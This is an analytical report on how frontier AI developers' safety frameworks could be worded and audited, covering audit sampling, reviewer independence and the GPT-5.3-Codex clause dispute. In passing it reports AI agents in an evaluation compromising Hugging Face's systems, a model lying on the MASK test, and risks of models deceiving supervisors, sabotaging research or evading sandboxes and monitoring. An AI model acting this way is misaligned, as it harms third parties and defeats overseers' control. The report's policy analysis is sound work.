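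The August version of METR's example sets a numerical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR attaches a security level to that threshold and requires identity checks on users before they get the advanced capabilities. It also warns that its safeguards may not be sufficient and that it has not always explained how to measure a threshold. In November it added that it does not believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels. METR provides the form of a good commitment but leaves developers to write and defend much of the content. For example, it tells them in a bracketed note to add a justification for their trigger points.

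The November version also has a key showing which passages come from the European code, which from California's frontier AI law and which from neither. The key serves roughly the same purpose as the ISO and IEC distinction between "must" and "shall", but readers do not need to learn a special meaning for either verb.

### Rules, principles and an unsettled science

METR's caution reflects a serious objection to rewriting commitments so that they can be checked. Nobody yet knows how best to test a frontier model, so a precise requirement could tie a company to a bad test. Companies also keep their wording loose because they fear liability, but the objection about testing would hold even if they didn't.

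Regulators have debated the same question for decades as a choice between rules and principles. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with driving. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. Rules give more certainty and are usually easier to verify and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage people to tick boxes or look for loopholes. The paper cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company fitted diesel cars with software that detected official tests and cut emissions while they ran. Principles last longer and leave room for better methods, but they are harder to check. "The company shall apply appropriate safeguards" is a principle in this sense, even though it uses "shall".

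Schuett and colleagues think the level of detail can vary within a set of rules. They advised keeping requirements on evaluations fairly abstract for the time being, because good practice did not yet exist and drawing out everything a model can do still depended more on skill than on established method. They thought requirements on reporting should be quite specific, because it was already reasonably clear what governments needed to know and companies had commercial reasons to withhold it.

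Their advice is from 2024, but the science is still unsettled. Khan wrote in June 2026 that the main obligations in OpenAI's proposal rested on methods that did not yet exist. There was no agreed method for measuring loss of control or how much AI was speeding up its own development, or even for testing cyber and biological capabilities. Khan argues that a duty to monitor something nobody can define cannot bind anyone until there is a way to measure it.

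In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues described a related dilemma in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. To address this, the law lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and lets public bodies verify the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues expect choices such as how detailed the frameworks should be to shape California's handling of AI risk for years.

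This debate is mostly about government rules, and some of it doesn't apply well to a company writing its own. One reason Schuett and colleagues gave for leaving requirements abstract was that companies had the expertise. A developer can't use that reason to justify vagueness in its own framework. It can still say that nobody, itself included, knows enough to be specific, and for some risks that is true. But Schuett and colleagues also assumed that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they wanted regulators and other outsiders to closely oversee how companies applied any principle. A voluntary framework can easily include principles without that oversight.

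Stelling and colleagues note that a company that publishes fewer commitments may have stronger internal processes than one that publishes many. If critics and auditors reward precise text, companies may put their effort into the text rather than their internal processes.

### Process rules, review dates and outcomes

A developer can make a commitment precise without fixing the test by specifying the process. It could write: "Before release, the company shall give an outside laboratory at least 20 working days of access to the model without its safeguards, and the laboratory shall choose its own methods." This would stay useful as methods improved, and it would be harder to game than a fixed test because the company could not prepare for known questions. An auditor could check the dates, the access and the contract. However, the company could meet every requirement by using a weak laboratory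 that missed the danger. The auditor would find that the company followed the process, which readers might easily mistake for a finding that the model was safe.

A commitment could also give each threshold a review date. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that exact numerical thresholds, such as those based on training compute, are especially likely to become obsolete. METR's figure for cyberattacks may have become obsolete within fifteen months of publication. By November 2026, Singer and colleagues had reported that models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities, so a developer that had copied the figure might already have needed a higher one.

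Out-of-date numbers are a bigger problem in a statute, which only a legislature can change, than in a framework that a company can quickly revise itself. But because revision is easy, the company might loosen a threshold when a profitable model is about to cross it. A review clause can guard against both problems: "The company shall publish a review of this threshold by 30 June 2027. The threshold shall remain in force until the company replaces it, and no replacement shall apply to a model that the company has already begun to test." If the threshold lapsed on the review date instead of remaining in force by default, the company would benefit from doing nothing.

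Rules about outcomes look attractive because they leave the method open. ISO and IEC prefer them where a test exists, and the history of nuclear power offers some support. Schuett and colleagues recount that American regulators began with specific requirements for power plants, then moved towards principles from the 1990s because the detailed rules were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. But the nuclear regulators started with more expertise than the industry, which is not the case with AI.

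Outcome rules also need something to measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safety frameworks typically have no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike in aviation and nuclear power. If a developer wrote that the annual probability of a catastrophe shall stay below one in a million, no auditor could check it. An auditor would learn little by waiting, because a company that ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every year would have a 60% chance of getting through fifty years without one. Outcome rules work better for frequent, smaller failures, such as how many ways around a company's safeguards outsiders find each month and how long the company takes to fix them.

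Developers could adapt an accounting practice for commitments that have to stay general. Where a law is too vague to serve as a criterion, ICAEW says management can write a "basis of preparation" explaining how it has applied the law to its business and why, and the accountant then uses both documents. Similarly, a developer could keep "appropriate safeguards" in its framework and, before testing each model, publish a dated statement of the tests, pass marks and safeguards it considers appropriate for that model. The developer would still set its own standard, and could set a low one, but it would have to do so before it knew the results, and anyone could compare the statement with the previous model's.

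## Gathering evidence and reaching an audit finding

To audit a testable commitment, an auditor has to obtain evidence, compare it with the commitment and report the result. The choice between "shall", "should" and "may" affects only the comparison. The auditor's access to evidence, and any incentive to overlook problems, depend on arrangements outside the text of the commitment.

### An audit from scope to report

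Suppose a framework contains this requirement: "The company shall complete a full evaluation of each available model no more than 180 days after completing the previous one." An auditor following ISO's auditing guide would work roughly as follows.

1. Agree the scope with whoever commissioned the audit, for example every model that customers could use in 2026. Models that only the company's own staff used would then fall outside it.
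2. Fix the criteria: the exact clause, the version in force on each date, and what the company means by "full" and "complete".
3. Collect evidence. The auditor might compare the company's evaluation log with dated test reports and then interview the staff who ran the tests. An email from an outside laboratory that took part is stronger evidence than a log the company could have edited.
4. Reach a finding. If the log and the laboratory's email both put 183 days between two evaluations, the auditor records a nonconformity and cites the clause and the two dates.
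5. Report the scope, the criteria, the findings and anything the auditor could not examine, after giving the company a chance to correct factual errors.

The breach is certain because the gap between evaluations was 183 days and the limit was 180. If the company had written "every six months", the same gap might have conformed, since six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days. The dates don't show how good either evaluation was. The late one could have been excellent, and the company could have conformed by running a worthless test on day 179.

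When Anthropic revised its safety policy in October 2024, it acknowledged several procedural problems from the first year, including an evaluation that ran three days late, unclear documentation and standard optimisations left out of its testing. It judged that these problems had posed minimal risk. The delay is the easiest to prove, and an auditor who had only a deadline to check would have found nothing else. The missing optimisations matter more for safety, because weak testing can make a model look less capable than it is.

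### Major, minor and merely advised

Certification bodies audit management systems under ISO/IEC 17021-1. In its 2015 edition, a nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can add up to a major one, because together they suggest that the system is failing. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body has to verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity, but for a minor one it only has to accept the company's plan to correct it.

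Applied to the 180-day clause and some neighbouring cases, the rules would work out roughly like this:

| What the auditor finds | What the auditor can record |
|---|---|
| One evaluation was three days late | Minor nonconformity |
| Five of the last six evaluations were late | Probably a major nonconformity |
| Nobody recorded when evaluations finished | Nonconformity if the framework requires the record; otherwise, that the interval is unknown |
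| The company skipped a test that it "should" run | At most, an opportunity for improvement |
| The evaluation was on time but superficial | Conformity, unless the framework defines "full" |

Auditors use the term "opportunity for improvement" for something worth mentioning that does not breach a requirement. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lets them record such opportunities unless the certification scheme prohibits it, but they must not record a nonconformity as one. To keep a client happy, an auditor therefore can't report a breached "shall" as a mere suggestion. A developer that adopted only the standards' verbs would not get this protection unless its reviewer also agreed to the grading rules.

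The grades also depend on what the system is for. A quality management system has a fairly clear intended result, which is products that consistently meet their requirements. If a developer defined the intended result of its framework as keeping catastrophic risk low, releasing one dangerous model without testing it could be a major nonconformity by itself. The same release might be a minor lapse if the developer defined the result as running an orderly review process and that process otherwise worked.

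### What a clean sample proves

Auditors seldom examine every record. Suppose a developer made 200 release decisions in a year, counting small updates, and 10 of them broke a rule. An auditor picks 20 at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the 10 is:

P(no breaches) = (190/200) × (189/199) × … × (171/181) ≈ 0.34

If a company broke its rule in 5% of cases, a competent and honest auditor who examined 20 decisions would still find no breaches about one time in three. The auditor would need to examine 51 decisions to have a 95% chance of catching at least one breach. Even if the company had broken the rule 26 times, an auditor who examined 20 decisions would have a 5% chance of finding nothing.

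An auditor who checks 20 of 200 decisions and finds no breaches can therefore report that result, but not that the company complied. Even the narrower statement depends on the auditor having chosen the sample at random and being able to recognise a breach. ISO's guide also allows auditors to choose by judgement, for instance by picking rushed releases. This may find more problems, but the auditor can't use the results to calculate a probability. If the company chooses the files, the sample is worth very little as evidence.

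Developers release few major models in a year, so an auditor can and should examine every decision to release one. The auditor should use sampling for records too numerous to read in full, such as those of minor updates, grants of access to model weights and exemptions from safety filters.

### Scoring companies from the outside

Most people who want to know whether a developer kept its commitments have no access to its records. Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments is the fullest attempt to answer the question from public material. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports, and scored each company 1 or 0 on each of 30 indicators.

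| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The researchers gave a company a 1 on an indicator when they found a document from the company sufficient to show that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 when they found none. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their conduct, so a company could keep a promise without publishing evidence and still get a 0. OpenAI's score therefore doesn't mean that it kept five of every six promises. In an audit, most of the zeros would count as missing evidence, not as nonconformities.

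The security of model weights shows the problem best. The companies had promised to protect their weights, but eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The abstract gives the average score as 17%, while the results section gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure fits the individual scores reported. Some of the companies that scored zero may have had poor security. Others may have had good reasons not to describe it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and a few hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

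High scores can mislead as well. The companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but half of them made no models that produce either, so the commitment did not apply and they received full marks. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers say they credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard because the text provided no way to weigh it against contrary behaviour.

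Better wording would have helped with the last of these problems, because a narrower promise about children would have been easier to score, but it would not have revealed anything about security. For that, Wang and colleagues recommend including disclosure in the commitments, such as a report from each company after six months on what it did to meet each one. Anthropic now publishes something similar on its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026. There it describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, though an auditor would want to know which it was meeting and which it was still working towards.

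### What a reviewer with access could examine

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes options for how an outside party could check a developer against its own framework. It uses the term "review" rather than "audit" because audits tend to be more formal and to give more assurance. The paper does not report on actual reviews, and one co-author works at METR, which it lists as a possible reviewer.

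They compare six kinds of firm. No kind has both deep knowledge of frontier AI and long experience of compliance reviews:

| Reviewer | Knowledge of AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Handling of sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
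| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

A developer could hire two firms together, such as an accounting firm that knows how to test whether a company follows its procedures and an evaluation firm that can tell whether a test of a model was serious. This would make the contract more complicated and might leave some doubt about which firm is responsible for the result.

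Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers. Suppose a framework requires a safety officer to approve every release in writing.

- Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, would show whether the company has a safety officer. Few frameworks even describe one. When Stelling and colleagues looked for a dedicated executive in charge of risk, only Anthropic had documented such a post in detail.
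- Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, would show whether the officer approved each release.
- Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff, attending meetings and following a piece of work from start to finish. It might reveal that the officer always approved within minutes, after the marketing department had announced the date.
- Technical evidence includes system logs and the reviewer's own tests. A log might show that the model went live an hour before the approval.

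A reviewer limited to organisation charts and public documents could truthfully report no breach in all four situations. Deeper access makes the finding more reliable but also creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees may also keep quiet in interviews because they fear their managers, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement or stand to gain from a launch. Anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection can make such silence less likely, and Anthropic publishes a policy that covers both reports of noncompliance and retaliation.

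The reviewer also has to decide how to assess vague commitments. One option is to grade the framework's sentences as written, which is cheap and easy for outsiders to follow but leaves a lot to interpretation. Another is to translate each commitment into controls, which are specific practices that a reviewer can verify are in place or not. In one of the paper's examples, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after the model's release, and the controls include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing the threats every quarter and meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls. A third option is to grade each process's maturity on a five-level scale, from improvised to fully optimised, and count the company as compliant if it reaches a target level.

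Controls weaken the case for rewriting frameworks in standards language, at least for auditors, because a reviewer can audit a loosely worded framework if the company has turned it into a list of yes-or-no checks. But the company, or a firm it pays, usually writes the list, and the public may never see it. All five controls could also be in place even if the safety case was wrong. "Shall", "should" and "may" would still be useful earlier, when someone has to decide which sentences in the framework need controls and which are only advice.

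Homewood and colleagues end with three packages. In the minimalist one, an accounting firm reads structural evidence and grades the framework without translating it, and the company announces that a review took place. No findings delay a release. In the comprehensive one, the firm brings in specialists and uses all four tiers of evidence every twelve months. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. With either package, a company could tell the public that an independent firm had reviewed its compliance.

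Brundage and colleagues address this ambiguity in *Frontier AI Auditing* by proposing four "AI Assurance Levels", which run from audits of a particular system over a limited period to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. If the auditor stated the level, readers would know how thorough the audit was, which they can't learn from the word "shall".

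### Promises of outside review and published results

Developers' promises of outside review cover different things. G42's yearly audit and Anthropic's procedural review both concern compliance with the company's own framework. Homewood and colleagues note that OpenAI commits to third-party audits of its security controls. OpenAI's framework is much looser about outside tests for dangerous capabilities, committing to them only if an evaluator is available, the work is feasible and the company considers that a deployment warrants them.

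In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on the danger that the company's own models might carry out sabotage rests on eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A purely procedural reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote the report, that the right people approved it and that it came out on time, but would not check whether any of the eight claims is true. The report includes an assessment of the argument by Claude, but this is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

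Anthropic has a separate arrangement for outside review of the reasoning in these reports, but its policy requires this review only in limited cases. The policy describes the ideal reviewer as "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers, so management no longer chooses them alone.

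METR published one such review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October 2026. Its terms matter as much as its findings. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say that after its comments they changed minor wording and clarified some points but did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced broader access for independent evaluators.

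Anthropic did not use its veto, which is reassuring about this review but less so about reviews in general, because a vetoed review would leave no public trace. Jurkovic and colleagues were also assessing an argument about risk rather than compliance. No frontier developer appears to have published the full results of an outside compliance review of its safety framework.

A company can also still refuse access. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. An outside evaluator with no contract or legal power can do little about a refusal except publicise it.

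Some of the best evidence of lapses has come from the companies themselves. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its bioweapon classifiers, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with such weapons, had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. It also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. People outside the company could hardly have discovered the classifier lapse. An auditor inside the company could have missed it too, because even a random sample of customers' conversations would not have included any of the contractors'.

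It is harder to say whether the lapse was a nonconformity. Anthropic promises in its policy to keep classifiers in place, but it also lists "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards" among its protections. If someone had formally exempted the contractors, an auditor would ask to see the decision and the reasons. If nobody had, the company would seem to have failed to maintain a protection it had promised. The auditor would also have to apply at least two versions of the policy, because no version since October 2024 has stayed in force for 11 months.

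A company has little reason to invent a lapse, so a disclosure like this is more credible than an announcement of success. But it covers only the failures that the company noticed and chose to report.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the company's own risk criteria

Some AI companies already submit to regular audits against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation that states its requirements with "shall". ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an accredited certification body, had certified it, and Amazon's cloud business had announced a certificate for several of its AI services a few weeks earlier. These certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. In 2025 ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit organisations against the standard.

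When institutions support it, the standard's vocabulary lets an auditor check each requirement and reach a finding on it. An organisation "shall" assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat them and keep records of both. It "shall" also compare its controls with a reference list and justify leaving any out, which amounts to "comply or explain". ISO and IEC accompany the controls with advice that uses "should".

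However, the organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. One of the controls requires it to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems, and to specify the criteria for doing so. Suppose one developer decides not to release a model that gives a novice any help with a biological weapon, and another decides that moderate help is acceptable. Both could document their criteria, follow them and earn the certificate. The auditor would have checked that each company has a risk management system and uses it, but could tell the public very little about which company's models are safer.

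ISO and IEC had good reason not to set a single risk limit, since the standard has to suit both a hospital that buys a scheduling tool and a company that trains frontier models. But a developer could therefore use "shall" throughout its framework, pass an accredited audit every year and still decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. Readers of a certificate should also check its scope, since a company can have only some of its products or offices certified.

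### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Clear criteria, numerical limits and trained auditors are not enough if the auditors have a reason to report good news. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The limits were numerical, such as 150 milligrams per cubic metre for particulate matter, a common measure of smoke, so vague wording could not explain the results. The state regulator had to approve the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own.

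*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors then repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate readings.

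Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors knew the exact criterion and chose numbers to meet it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings wrongly showed a plant within the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants polluted less.

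Because the researchers changed several things at once, the trial can't show how much each contributed. Smoke is also easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, and a frontier developer's auditor would have a more valuable reputation to protect than a small firm in Gujarat. But an auditor who wanted to please the developer could choose a lenient interpretation of "appropriate safeguards" instead of inventing a measurement, and a second auditor would find that dishonesty much harder to prove.

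*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did, and also when the same individuals had audited the factory before. The study was observational, so the factories may have differed in other ways. ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats a certification body's income from its clients as a potential threat to its impartiality and bars it from offering any consultancy on management systems, but does not stop the client from choosing the certifier.

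Even an honest auditor can certify a company that has the procedures on paper but doesn't use them in its daily work. Researchers call this symbolic certification. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) surveyed 172 companies in China certified under ISO 9000, the family of quality standards. It found that how seriously they applied the standard varied with their customers' preferences and how closely those customers monitored them. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) studied nine industrial organisations in Canada certified for environmental management, and found much ceremonial behaviour intended to show auditors that the organisation conformed.

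Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash found that American facilities that joined ISO 14001, the environmental standard, reduced their toxic emissions more than similar facilities that did not. Certification seems to help some organisations improve while only making others look better, and the certificate alone doesn't show which has happened. The finding from China is probably the most relevant to frontier developers, because few of their customers could judge whether a safety framework was in daily use.

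Signatories of the White House accord agreed to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess their controls, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai adds that a narrow audit can mislead as easily as a biased auditor if customers take a favourable report on a few controls as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, published methods and independent quality checks on the assessors.

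Desai runs Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic, and Fortune states beside the article that the firm sells the kind of accredited assurance she discusses. Rules that favoured accredited firms would bring Schellman business. Still, her description of the gap fits Mascellino's account of the accord, which mentions no qualifications for the auditor. Homewood and colleagues, whose paper predates the accord, also warn that auditors want to keep large clients and that selling other services to the same company can bias a review.

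Her remedies would deal with incompetence and hidden conflicts of interest better than with the open conflict that comes from being chosen and paid by the company under review. The auditors in Gujarat had official approval too. The changes tested there would be awkward to copy exactly, since random assignment needs a supply of qualified firms and the accord has only six signatories. But the companies could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could appoint each auditor and pay them from it. The companies could also let a second team repeat a random tenth of the first team's checks, without telling the first team in advance which ones.

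## Settling disputed wording and tracking changes to the text

An honest auditor with full access may still be unable to reach a finding if the company and its critics read a commitment differently, or if the company has changed the text. OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 led to the best-documented dispute so far over what a sentence in a safety framework means.

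### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The main table of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists each capability threshold, the "associated risk of severe harm" and, in the last column, the safeguards. For models with High capability in cybersecurity, one entry there calls for safeguards against misalignment, at OpenAI's High standard, "for large-scale internal deployment".

A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its supervisors or sabotaging research. Internal deployment is use by the company's own staff. The entry does not mention autonomy, but the risk column beside it does. OpenAI warns there that "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire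 cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report it published with the model, says in its introduction that the company was treating a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, "activating the associated safeguards". Much later in the report, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous and could be read as requiring the misalignment safeguards for High cyber capability alone. The "intended meaning" was that a model needed them only if it also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

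The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's new law, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. A spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

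Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading the documents that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, but does not give their reasoning. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which made the allegation.

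### Which reading fits the text

OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. A model with High capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk", and OpenAI describes the risk that misalignment safeguards address "in conjunction with" autonomy. OpenAI can therefore argue that a model without long-range autonomy poses no such risk to minimise.

The critics' reading fits the text better. The disputed entry already lists two conditions, High capability and large-scale internal deployment, and the drafter could have added a third there. In another table, OpenAI calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked area. That instruction is in the row on long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", so OpenAI could say that it concerns only autonomous models, although the sentence itself does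 not include that limit.

The passage in OpenAI's framework that is hardest to reconcile with the company's reading is the list of claims that could show that safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. The first claim is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". OpenAI could therefore have argued in a safeguards report that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, and the Safety Advisory Group would have had to judge whether the argument was good enough. On OpenAI's reading, the same argument meant that the requirement did not apply.

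An online review from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already treated cyber capability as the trigger for these safeguards, as the critics later did. This supports their reading only weakly, because the reviewer was comparing cybersecurity with the other risk categories and was not considering autonomy.

OpenAI would have needed good evidence to rely on a lack of autonomy, and the evidence it published was mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of multi-stage cyberattacks. However, OpenAI wrote that its own attack simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust evaluation for long-range autonomy.

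In the same report, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use took place after the fact and would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. An auditor who accepted the critics' reading could therefore have taken much of the evidence for a nonconformity from OpenAI itself. The auditor would still have needed to know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model, because the clause applies to "large-scale" internal deployment and not to the public release that attracted the attention. The framework does not define "large-scale".

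### What has happened since

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding appears to have followed. In May 2026 OpenAI named a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under the California law. The second of three cyber tiers in that document is described in much the same words as the High threshold, but the document has no counterpart to the disputed clause. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate safety mitigations".

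In July, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The disputed safeguards are meant to address this danger, that a model causes harm while its developer is using it internally. However, the incident does not settle what the clause means, and an evaluation may not count as large-scale internal deployment.

The incident also started a second argument over the framework. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved appeared to have met the criteria for Critical, the level above High, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought "a plain reading" supported Calvin. OpenAI had evidently not rated that model Critical, since it later called Astra, which was not involved in the incident, its first Critical model.

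OpenAI does not appear to have published a revision of the disputed clause. Its September announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* addressed the same subject as the clause, describing testing alignment and closely monitoring behaviour during internal deployment.

### Rewriting the clause with "shall"

Nobody in the February dispute questioned how binding the clause was. OpenAI could have pointed out that the column is headed "guidelines" and called the entry advice. It argued instead that the condition for applying the safeguards had not been met. Suppose the framework had used the ISO and IEC verb:

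> The company shall apply safeguards against misalignment that meet the High standard to any large-scale internal deployment.

With the same risk column beside it, OpenAI could have given exactly the same answer. The ambiguity was in the trigger, and to remove it the drafter would have had to choose one. The following versions all use "shall" correctly:

| The company shall apply the safeguards to … | Finding for GPT-5.3-Codex | What people could still dispute |
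|---|---|---|
| any model it treats as High in cybersecurity, whether or not the model is autonomous | Probably a nonconformity | Whether internal use was large-scale |
| any model it treats as High in cybersecurity that also has long-range autonomy | No nonconformity if the model lacked autonomy | Whether proxy tests can show that |
| any model it treats as High in cybersecurity, unless the Safety Advisory Group has recorded before internal use why the model lacks long-range autonomy | Depends on whether the record exists | Whether the reasons are good |

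The second version expresses what OpenAI says it meant. It would have settled the argument about wording, but led to another about how to measure the condition, since OpenAI has no reliable test for it. The third version is easier to audit because OpenAI would have to produce a dated document.

Another ISO and IEC practice, keeping requirements out of explanatory material, would have helped more than the choice of verb. If OpenAI had labelled the risk column as explanation and put every condition in the safeguards column, readers would have known that the words about autonomy did not limit the requirement. To make those words limit it, OpenAI would have had to move them to the safeguards column.

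Gallagher describes two other disputes in which the commitment's trigger or scope mattered more than its verb. Google had committed to new evaluations when a model update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new evaluations, Google first said that the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later said that it had also run additional ones. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that the updated mode was already running on this newer model.

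xAI had a numerical limit, which ought to have been easier to apply. According to Gallagher, its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and explained that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. A drafter could prevent that argument with "any model, whatever its intended use", but would first have to think of it.

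### Who decides what a standard means

Users of ISO 9001 who are unsure what a requirement means can send a question through their national standards body to the committee responsible for the standard. The committee takes yes-or-no questions and publishes the answers it agrees on. It can explain a requirement this way but cannot add one.

If the text itself is faulty, ISO and IEC can publish a correction, long known as a technical corrigendum. They reserve corrections for errors and ambiguities that arose during drafting or publication and could lead people to apply the standard wrongly or unsafely. Changing what the members agreed requires an amendment, on which they vote.

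OpenAI presented its note on GPT-5.3-Codex as an explanation of what the framework had always meant, but its promise of clearer wording suggests a correction. If the critics are right, the note added a condition and was therefore an amendment. Under ISO's procedures, a company whose certificate depended on the answer could not decide by itself which of these it was. ISO's committees are not wholly disinterested, because their members often work for companies that use the standards, but one company would have to persuade the others. The committee also answers the question in general terms and leaves the individual case to the certification body.

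OpenAI has no such separation. Its Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The same group assesses the safeguards and also endorsed the view that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. Everyone involved below the board works for OpenAI, which wants to use and sell the model.

Outsiders may not know which staff do the work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

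Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model's release. She wants AI to have something similar to American financial accounting, where a specialist nonprofit writes the standards under a federal regulator's oversight, so that companies do not write the rules for their own audits. She also cites an opposing view from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

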